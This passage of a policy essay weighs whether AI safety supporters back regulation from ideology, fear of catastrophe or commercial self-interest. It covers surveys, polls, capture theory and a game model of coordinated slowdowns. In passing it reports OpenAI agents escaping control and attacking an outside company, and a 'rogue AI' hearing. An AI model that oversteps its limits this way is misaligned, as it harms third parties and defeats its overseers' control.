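where $R$ is support for a rule, $L$ is how far left the person is, $B$ is how likely they think a catastrophe is, $X$ stands for age, education and place, and $e$ is everything else. A large $b$ would mean that progressives and conservatives who fear AI equally still disagree about the rule, which would point to ideology. A large $c$ with a small $b$ would point to belief in the risk. If ideology changes people's beliefs about the risk, however, holding $B$ fixed hides that part of its effect. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help, because it would show whether they became afraid before or after they began to want rules.

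Questions about unrelated rules would help too. Someone who wants licenses for AI models but fewer restrictions on housing is not acting on a general preference for regulation. The LessWrong users described earlier are a little like this, since they lean slightly against minimum wages and have little faith in officials.

### The liberty score

AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers and EAs comes closest to providing the data needed for this test. It measured three moral values: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes people with high liberty scores as valuing individual freedom, resisting government control and defending the right to personal wealth, and people with low scores as more open to government intervention. The liberty scale is therefore closer to what critics have in mind than the label "progressive"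 is. Scores in both groups were spread around the middle, with alignment researchers leaning slightly toward liberty and EAs slightly away from it.

AE Studio called the difference significant and reported it as $U = 16{,}035$, $p \approx 0$. To calculate $U$, one pairs every alignment researcher with every EA and counts the pairs in which the researcher has the higher score, with ties counting half. About 125 researchers and 250 EAs make 31,250 pairs, so 16,035 is only 51% of them. Measured in standard deviations, the distance from an even split is

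$$z=\frac{U-n_1n_2/2}{\sqrt{n_1n_2(n_1+n_2+1)/12}}=\frac{16{,}035-15{,}625}{\sqrt{31{,}250\times 376/12}}\approx 0.4,$$

which chance could easily produce. The reported $p$ therefore doesn't fit the reported sample sizes. It would fit if AE Studio had left some people out of this test. With 200 EAs, for example, the same $U$ would be 64% of the pairs and $z$ would be about 4.3. The anonymized answers are public in the code repository *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can recount. In the meantime, it is safer to conclude that alignment researchers value liberty at least about as much as EAs do. That is still awkward for anyone who thinks the field attracts people with a special fondness for government control.

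AE Studio also tried to predict researchers' opinions from their personality and moral values. It used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their liberty score is above a certain value. AE Studio gave extra weight to the rarer answers so that the model could not do well by always guessing the most common one. The liberty score was the most useful single predictor of responses to the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

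A random forest's importance score measures how much a trait helps with the sorting, but not in which direction. The published result therefore doesn't establish that people who value liberty more are the ones who oppose a pause, though one would expect it. The predictors were also all psychological traits, so liberty was not tested against political identity or belief in a catastrophe. If people who value liberty more do oppose a pause, the result is still some evidence for the ideology path, because attitudes to government would then divide people who all work on AI risk.

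A breakdown of support for a pause by political identity would be more useful, but AE Studio's article does not include one. The totals alone settle very little. Suppose exactly 60% of the researchers supported a pause and 55% were progressive. Even if every progressive supported it, so did at least

$$\frac{0.60-0.55}{1-0.55}\approx 11\%$$

of the others. But all of the others may have supported it, in which case progressives were the less enthusiastic group. The four conservatives in the sample are too few to analyze separately. The breakdown by publication record, which the respondent Kai Williams made, concerns experience rather than politics.

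The question also did not distinguish people who wanted a full pause from people who wanted a dramatic slowing, as Berg agreed when a reader raised the point. It did not specify who would enforce either one, and AE Studio suggested asking researchers in future about a government-enforced pause.

### Left-leaning founders who dislike regulation

Leaning left isn't enough to make people want regulation, as a survey of technology founders shows. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) surveyed nearly 700 founders and compared them with campaign donors, the general public and Stanford students. The founders overwhelmingly supported Democrats, and they were typically at least as liberal as Democratic donors on redistribution, globalization and social issues. But their views on regulation closely resembled those of Republican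 donors.

According to Good Authority, 74% of the founders wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democratic citizens. A majority of the founders agreed that government should regulate markets lightly and then redistribute the wealth generously. More than 75% rejected the label "libertarian", and Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) explains that the researchers had to invent the word "liberal-tarian" to describe them.

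Broockman and colleagues found that economic interests, such as founders' interest in avoiding rules that cost them money, demographics, and geography each explained only part of the pattern. Broockman told PsyPost that the founders' skepticism was not specific to the technology industry. Stanford students majoring in computer science already shared many of the founders' views, while biology majors did not.

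Alignment researchers come largely from the same pool of technically trained people as the founders, so they may have started with similar doubts about regulation. If they did, something other than their left lean must have overcome those doubts in the case of AI, and fear of a catastrophe is the natural candidate. The comparison is limited, though, because people who start companies probably like free markets more than people who take research jobs do. Founders' general views are also an imperfect guide to how they would treat a technology that frightened them, since a founder who wants weaker unions could still favor strict rules for dangerous pathogens.

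### What voters think

Conservatives are too rare in AI safety for anyone to compare them reliably with their progressive colleagues. Among ordinary voters, both groups are large.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, as were those who knew more about AI. Political ideology and trust in government made no detectable difference. In an experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals and preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, but it did not depend on whether they were on the left or the right.

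This is the best evidence for the risk path, but it pools data from seven countries, which could hide an American divide. The proposals also dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, rather than with human extinction. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) likewise found that support for legal rules depended on whether people thought the European Union's regulation went far enough, rather than on partisan cues. We can't infer much about causes from that, because thinking the current rules are too weak is nearly the same as wanting stronger ones.

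American polls give mixed results on whether Republicans and Democrats differ over AI. A June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, found no difference between the parties, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. A June 2025 Pew survey, excerpted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), found almost none, and Republicans had been more worried in the preceding years. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) found Republicans slightly more afraid than Democrats that regulation would be too light. But Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll described in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) are among the surveys that show a clear gap in the opposite direction. An April 2025 poll by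 Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, had already found a gap.

| Source and date of poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | A careful approach is better than moving as fast as possible | 75% | 75% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
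| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict regulation | 42% | 48% |
| Annenberg, June and July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The questions differ too much for the table to prove a trend. Napolitan News Service surveyed only 1,000 voters, so its six-point gap may be due to chance. The 22-point gap found by the Annenberg Public Policy Center is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is roughly 7 points. It also cannot be a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, because the interviews ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

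Eichen and colleagues concluded that party had no significant effect on support for regulation after they adjusted for other characteristics, including ideology. Most American liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what party could have explained. Their result is therefore compatible with politics affecting support for regulation.

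But the effect can't be very large. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of all respondents thought the government had done too little, compared with 80% of Democrats, so even a group made up entirely of average Democrats would be only 12 points higher. Most Republicans who disagreed thought the amount of regulation was about right. Only 9% of Republicans thought there was too much, compared with 8% of Democrats. A left lean could therefore explain only why AI safety researchers want rules somewhat more often than other Americans do.

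Researchers do differ from voters in how much they care about AI. The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a sharp rise in September 2026. Few voters would change jobs or give away much of their income over AI policy, and party preference doesn't explain why some people in the field do.

### Support from the right

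In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico and a conservative, argued at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin five things his audience valued: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Most progressive researchers ask for less severe measures than he did. He wanted a worldwide end to superintelligence development, with strict regulation, treaties and a campaign to make building it shameful.

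Miller had followed AI risk for many years, so his views are weak evidence of what conservatives in general believe. Other speakers were also hostile to the AI industry, but often for other reasons, such as lost jobs, sexualized chatbots, censorship of conservatives and disrespect for Christianity. People in the AI safety community argued over whether these speakers were allies. Skeptics pointed out that a company could answer several of these complaints by selling a chatbot with conservative opinions, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They also doubted that nationalists would accept the international controls needed for a worldwide halt. Others replied that shared opposition to building superintelligence was enough, because allies need to agree only on the matter at hand.

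The skeptics are right about chatbots, but some of the other complaints overlap with safety concerns more than the skeptics admit. Someone who fears that AI will take every job has reason to want to slow it down and to doubt that beating China justifies every sacrifice. They could support a pause without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

AE Studio took a different approach with Republican lawmakers. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published days after Trump's election in November 2024, argues that preventing AI from disempowering humanity is conservative "in the most fundamental sense". AE Studio had met congressional staff and members of the House's AI task force, and found them receptive once they understood how little anyone knows about how AI models work internally, especially when it also mentioned Chinese theft of American technology. It proposed research funding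 on the scale of the Manhattan Project and told conservatives that alignment did not require slowing progress.

That proposal shows one way ideology can matter, since two people who fear the same catastrophe may ask for different things, such as a regulator or a research program. But AE Studio was choosing arguments that Republicans would like, and it admitted that the neglected research it wanted the government to fund was the kind it did itself. Its pitch is also easy to accept because it suggests that safety requires no sacrifice. Lawmakers who welcomed it might oppose a rule that would make American companies lose their lead.

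Some Republican politicians have done more than hold sympathetic meetings. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a spending bill. A senator could oppose the ban to protect states' rights without wanting strict rules. Celeste Maloy's bill on AI testing is a clearer sign of support. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration* adds that several Trump allies had voiced concerns about AI and that one, Vivek Ramaswamy, had called for making developers liable for harm.

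The break-in at Hugging Face gave such Republicans a concrete example. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" in the autumn of 2026, Josh Hawley, a very conservative senator from Missouri, showed a slide about the break-in. An observer quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz called the hearing "extremely bipartisan" and thought every senator present wanted both stricter liability and new legislation. The observer was sympathetic to the field, and senators who attend such a hearing are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, the account fits the risk path, which predicts that worry will rise in both parties after an incident.

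### How the issue became partisan

AI safety was not clearly tied to either party when its advocates began working with the Biden administration. They had practical reasons, since Democrats held the White House and few expected Congress to act soon. But an executive order needs no Republican votes, so Biden's order on AI looked like a Democratic policy. Trump revoked it when he returned to office. Some advocates now regret not insisting on support from both parties. Others think Republican opposition is shallow and comes from a general dislike of regulation and a wish to undo whatever Biden did.

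The administration soon changed its language as well. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance shifted the subject from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity", and David Sacks praised the change as "bracing", as AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* recounts. Trump also signed an order against "woke AI", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

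"Woke AI" originally meant chatbots with progressive opinions, which is a separate issue from whether a model can break out of a sandbox. AE Studio warned in 2024 that people on the left were confusing extinction risk with bias, and that people on the right might dismiss all safety work as "woke". Trump and his allies later called Anthropic "woke" and "radical left". A Republican who accepts those labels can reject the company's proposals without considering their merits.

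*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares this process with the history of climate change. Activists presented climate change as a threat to everybody's children, but their remedies resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international cooperation. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades portraying the problem as a left-wing cause, and activists made this easier by taking sides on many unrelated issues.

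AI had not become that partisan by October 2026, when few Americans thought either party was better at handling it, according to the Los Angeles Times. If it does, it will be harder to test whether ideology explains support for regulation. Once one party favors strict AI rules and the other opposes them, people who want the rules will tend to vote for the first party, whatever their reasons for wanting them. A survey from 2024 is therefore likely to be better evidence on this question than one from 2028.

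### Judgment or reach

People in the field disagree about what harm its lack of conservatives does. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* focuses mainly on whether Republicans will listen. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit Earth and who spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, which would lead people to doubt that she believed in the asteroid. The article therefore advises AI safety organizations to avoid positions on unrelated issues, and prominent advocates to keep their other causes to themselves. One reader replied that the field should openly join the left, because people on the left would have been more suspicious of the profit motive and might have kept safety-minded researchers from joining AI companies.

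Berg's comparison with academia, by contrast, raises a doubt about the field's judgment. When nearly everyone in a field shares the same politics, they may fail to notice weak arguments for conclusions they like. This is less likely to distort technical work, since an experiment on whether a model deceives its testers should give the same result whatever the researcher's politics. Policy work is more vulnerable because it depends on questions such as how often officials would abuse a power to block models and how much it would matter if China took the lead. Conservatives tend to start from different assumptions about both. Libertarians in the field already raise the first question, but there may be hardly anyone inclined to press the second.

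If the field's only problem is reach, it can fix that with better arguments and more discipline on social media. If its judgment is also a problem, it has to recruit conservatives and let them change its proposals. Miller doubts that Anthropic would hire an open Trump supporter for its safety team, no matter how capable. AE Studio wants "genuine conservatives" to explain AI risk to lawmakers, but they would improve the field's judgment only if they also helped decide what to ask for.

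## Regulatory ambition as the explanation

Self-interest probably explains part of what AI companies ask of governments. It explains much less of what researchers and campaigners ask for, and there is little evidence that any of them want control over AI for its own sake. The companies' motives are hard to determine because a company that fears its own technology and a company that hopes to form a cartel would ask for many of the same rules.

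### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

One version of this explanation holds that companies seek profit through rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. The theory behind it comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries offer votes and money in return for favors only governments can grant, such as keeping new firms out of a market, and that they usually win out over the public. If a rule takes $1 from each of 100 million consumers and gives it to ten companies, each company gains $10 million and will lobby hard for the rule, while few consumers will write a letter over a dollar.

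Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Malone News adds the American meat inspection law of 1906. The large Chicago packers had favored federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. Their dispute with Congress was largely over who would pay for the inspectors, and they succeeded in having taxpayers do so. Smaller packers had to meet the federal requirements too.

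In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle added a second group to this account. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because they made money while their legal competitors were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. The two groups did not have to conspire or even meet.

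The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, later a main funder of Leading the Future, applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous. His bootleggers were executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI companies and protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, which he said left the largest banks larger.

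Yandle's theory assumes that some supporters of a regulation are sincere, so a critic who holds it can accept that most safety researchers mean what they say. Evidence of the researchers' sincerity therefore can't show that AI companies aren't supporting regulation for profit.

### Control for its own sake

The other version is about power, and its best statement doesn't assume that anyone starts with bad intentions. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off.

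According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks expects the officials who approve models to give developers "notes" that must be addressed before release. He thinks these notes would soon cover "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought". An official who can refuse a release without stating why can bargain for things unrelated to safety.

Andreessen says he has met officials who wanted control. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes him recalling that Biden officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". This is one side's account of private meetings, and he said he was partly paraphrasing. If it is accurate, the officials wanted an industry with few companies because it would be easier to direct, and people seeking power would then favor the same rules as people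 seeking profit.

Recent events show that arbitrary power is a real danger. On 12 June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker reports that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, says the government then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. It argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get permission, so requests would always be denied.

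But the officials in this case worked for an administration that had championed deregulation, and the safety movement did not direct them. So the episode is poor evidence of what activists want, though it is good evidence of what vague powers lead to.

People who wanted control for its own sake would probably ask for powers that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, such as power over political speech. The tests in Amodei's June framework cover no such powers. The proposed ban on superintelligence fits the theory that they want control even worse, because officials can't use a system that nobody may build. Abdul El-Sayed's proposed agency, which could also inspect laboratories, fits it better. As a safeguard, the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

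### Sacks's case against the companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would test frontier models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the body as industry-funded and federally overseen, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding. Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

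In August, Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. In remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, he said the body would answer to the government, which made the "self" in self-regulation "a total fig leaf", and that models would have to wait in line for testing. He pointed out that the federal agencies for aircraft and medicines take years to approve new products, and predicted that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

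The complaint that regulation would create a slow approval queue is different from the complaint that it is a scheme for regulatory capture, and the two are in some tension. A queue would most hurt the company with the best new model waiting to be sold, which is usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies would want a queue only if they all gained from moving slowly together.

Sacks came closer to that argument on 13 September, after Amodei and Altman had talked about slowing down. By then he chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In a post reprinted by Townhall (2026), he told the two companies that they held a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He said they should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can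 form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that "supersedes product liability" and for evaluators to police competitors who weren't even at the frontier.

Amodei has since rejected the idea that regulation should replace liability, in the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes. A company seeking regulation for its own benefit would normally want compliance to protect it from liability. But Amodei asks for a weaker liability standard than Europe's. Constantin reports that the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026.

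Sacks also argued that customers already penalize companies for unpredictable models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company rather than OpenAI's customers. Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders when the model does the work they need.

On antitrust, he advised the two companies simply to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but an agreement between competitors is exactly what creates the legal problem. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat such a deal as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Hanley and Rao (2026) dispute that the companies need a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks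 until Washington has better leadership.

### The cartel argument

The American Conservative explains why companies might gain from slowing down together. Training new models costs so much that developers lose money, but a company that cuts its spending alone will fall behind. If all slow down at once, each can save money without fear of being overtaken.

The magazine gives two precedents. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, a plan that helped inspire the National Recovery Administration. Earlier, railroads lobbied for laws requiring every company to publish its rates, because published rates immediately exposed any cartel member secretly undercutting the others. The magazine argues that evaluators inside AI companies would do the same job. It adds that an agreement with China would also restrain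 the cheap Chinese models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

The financial premise is stronger for some companies than for others. Townhall puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 through 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion, and expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026. But according to the political scientist Dave Karpf in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters by September. Anthropic's need for relief from competition was therefore shrinking when Amodei called for a slowdown.

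### A two-company game

Sacks's challenge was to slow down without asking anyone. A simple game shows why a company might refuse even if it sincerely wanted a slowdown. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is company A's result and the second is company B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
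| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. If A followed Sacks's advice and slowed down alone, it would get 0, and B would keep pushing the frontier.

A law can change this. If it imposes a penalty $f$ on racing, slowing becomes the better choice in every case when

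$$2-f<0 \quad\text{and}\quad 4-f<3,$$

that is, when $f$ is greater than 2. With a penalty between 1 and 2, slowing pays only if the other company slows as well, so each still needs a reason to trust the other.

The companies could also manage without a law if they expect to play the game many times. Suppose each slows down for as long as the other does, and races forever after the first betrayal. Let $\delta$ be the value of a result in the next round relative to the same result now. Keeping the promise pays if

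$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means $\delta\ge 1/2$. Sacks could fairly say that two companies with a long future need no regulator. But each must be able to see whether the other is cheating. And if recursive self-improvement let one betrayal settle the race, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

Mutual slowing may be worth 3 to a player because it makes a catastrophe less likely, or because it cuts training bills and keeps prices up. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so each player is tempted to cheat and wants inspectors and a penalty. A company's demand for a binding rule therefore doesn't show whether it fears a catastrophe or wants a cartel.

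But the two would behave differently after a deal. Suppose the numbers in the table are profits alone, and that a frightened company also counts a loss of $K$ whenever anyone races. If B races, A still does better by racing, since $2-K$ is more than $-K$. But if B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and $4-K$ by racing, so it keeps the deal whenever $K$ is above 1. A company that cares only about profit has a $K$ of zero and cheats as soon as it can do so without being punished. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two rival states and find a similar situation, which they call "Trust". Both states prefer a joint pause, and each hesitates to pause only because the other might exploit it.

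All this depends on the 0 for slowing alone, which Sacks in effect disputes. If customers prefer reliable models so strongly that slowing alone is worth 2.5, A should slow down even when B races. Experiments have generally assumed otherwise. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company whose rival is unsafe earns 2.0 in a round by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe. If the rival is safe, it earns 2.4 by being unsafe and 1.0 by being safe. Unsafe development has no penalty at first, but the accumulated risk may harm the company later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies for an average of ten rounds and found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. If companies resemble these players, one that slows down alone may not stay careful for long.

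One small real-world test of slowing down alone came when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one reaction reprinted by Freedom Bunker mocked the contrast. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, slowing down alone for a year would be ruinous for a developer.

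### Whom the thresholds spare

The design of a rule is better evidence of its supporters' motives than the fact that they want a rule. A company that wanted to keep newcomers out would favor fixed costs that apply to every firm, because they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion.

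The laws that Anthropic has supported, and its own June framework, work differently. With an exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing, and no company that the revenue test covers pays more than

$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 2\%$$

of its revenue. The framework also covers companies that earn little but spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. For them, the cost is at most 1% of that spending. Anthropic points to such exemptions when critics accuse it of capture, and for start-ups the answer is a good one. Townhall warns that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not, but under these rules a company that falls below the line escapes the duties rather than losing the right to compete.

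Thresholds are a weaker answer to the charge of a cartel. Swope's plan also exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. A cartel of large companies can tolerate small ones as long as they can't undercut it, and no small company can currently afford to train a frontier model. The burden would be proportionally heaviest for a challenger that had just crossed the threshold, the kind of rival an incumbent has most reason to fear.

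### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't take it back. So a law that lets officials withdraw a dangerous model is a nuisance for a company that keeps its weights secret but may be impossible to obey for one that publishes them, even though the same rule applies to both.

Townhall argues that Meta is the most exposed because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The American Conservative suggests that open models are the real target, and also defends them on safety grounds. When Hugging Face wanted to analyze an attack on its systems, Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity questions interfered, so the company used GLM, an open model, instead.

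The closed developers have not acted together on open models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in favor of open weights, according to Axios. OpenAI and Google would be unlikely to sign if they were plotting to get rid of open models. Axios doesn't list Anthropic among the signers, but Anthropic's caution could come from either commercial interest or concern about safety, since an open model undercuts its prices and one with dangerous abilities stays dangerous wherever people have copied it.

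A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts the open release of models that pass the same safety tests as its own. Its framework is mildly reassuring on this point because it bases its thresholds on computing power and money and adds no extra duty for open release.

### Whether the rules bind their authors

A rule that costs its author more than its rivals is hard to explain by ambition. The waiting period that Amodei wants may be such a rule. Anthropic's own 14-day version applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", and it exempts safety work. A company that is catching up would rarely have to wait. If Congress copied this design with a wait of 75 days, a rival four months behind the leader could make up as much as

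$$\frac{75}{120}\approx 62\%$$

of the gap during one wait. That is an upper limit, because the leader could go on working with its older models. And if the law applied to any company whose new model was much better than its last, followers would have to wait too and would gain less.

However, Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel would promise its members the same thing. The sentence doesn't prove that his motive is commercial, since anyone trying to persuade competitors to agree would write it, but it does mean the joint slowdown he proposes is not much of a sacrifice.

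### Who lobbied for what

If incumbents use rules to hold back challengers, leading companies should support regulation and trailing companies should oppose it. The table compares four measures.

| Measure | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Sacks; OpenAI did not back it but accepted it after it passed |
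| White House order on voluntary testing, May 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg |
| Industry-funded testing body, summer 2026 | Hassabis, Anthropic's Jack Clark | Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang |

The last two rows fit the prediction. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had told officials they favored the May order, before Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it. According to Semafor, the order would have created some oversight but no licensing system.

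Hassabis's proposal divided the industry in the same way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark called it "excellent", and Fortune (2026) reported that Altman and Musk both called it "thoughtful". But in August Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang each spoke to Trump against it. They said a regulator would cement the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, according to TVN24's *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa*. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with those three, so they are well placed to judge this, but all three men also had interests of their own. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers, who would buy them more slowly if they slowed down.

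Zuckerberg's part shows that an opponent of regulation can also try to capture it by influencing who the regulators are, which is one of the oldest ways to control regulation. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to scrap the plan but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach.

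Some of the proposal's backers don't fit the cartel story. Fortune lists as supporters the chief executives of Block, a payments company, and Box, which stores files for businesses. Companies like these buy AI rather than train frontier models, so they would pay the cartel's prices.

SB 1047, the first row, fits the prediction badly. It would have required developers of very expensive models to have safety plans and let the state sue them. OpenAI and Google opposed it although they led the field, and Musk supported it although his company, xAI, was a newcomer. A simple reading is that OpenAI and Google like mild or industry-run oversight and dislike rules with penalties, so self-interest leads them to seek weak rules rather than heavy ones.

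OpenAI's position has also moved with the politics. AI Now Institute says that companies insisted throughout 2023 that they were "pro-regulation", but that their promises did not last once power shifted. In September 2026, with Democrats expected to do well in the midterms, Chris Lehane of OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four Californian bills. Malone News quotes his conclusion: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." The term "policy window" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who found that interest groups keep proposals ready and wait for a crisis or an election. Regulatory ambition predicts this kind of timing. But OpenAI had also lost control of its own agents two months earlier, which could have frightened the company into changing its mind.

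Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently. It backed SB 53 when the White House was hostile to such laws, and it kept asking for regulation after the Pentagon blacklisted it. The New Indian Express considers this evidence against the regulatory capture explanation, because companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, since Anthropic could be hoping for a different regulator under a different president.

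The most damaging evidence against Anthropic concerns its lobbyists. After the November essay, Sacks asked whether Amodei was unaware of what the lobbyists had been pushing for, and said the capture "could not be more obvious". The draft federal bill that Charlie Bullock criticized supports part of this charge, because it fell well short of the essay. But the draft would have eased the burden on large developers without adding to the burden on small ones, which is not the scheme Sacks usually describes.

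### Groups with nothing to sell

PauseAI and ControlAI have no AI models to protect from competition. They and the politicians behind the proposed ban want measures that would prevent frontier developers from building the most valuable product they hope to make. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who would also gain nothing from a cartel, oppose case-by-case approval partly because they expect companies to capture the process. Profit can't explain these positions, although some of these groups depend on donors who may have their own motives.

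In Yandle's terms the campaigners are the Baptists, so Andreessen could accept that they are sincere and still expect the bootleggers, here the AI companies, to win. Policies on which the two groups disagree would test his theory. Campaigners want a halt or strict limits, with officials who can enforce them. The companies mostly want testing, and some have wanted it to be voluntary or run by the industry. If Congress passes only what the companies asked for, Andreessen will have been right about who wins.

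### Motive and effect

Several critics who dislike the companies' proposals still think their leaders are sincere. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, wrote in October 2025 that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one journalist's judgment, based on years of listening to companies' claims. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but this makes little difference to his argument. He writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

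Sincere people can write rules that an industry then captures. Officials may let them draft the tests because they know the most about the technology. They may also believe that their own company's practices are the safest and propose them as the standard for everyone. The New Indian Express argues that if a law requires a particular certificate for every model with a certain ability, it freezes the companies' ranking on the day it takes effect. That would happen even if nobody intended it.

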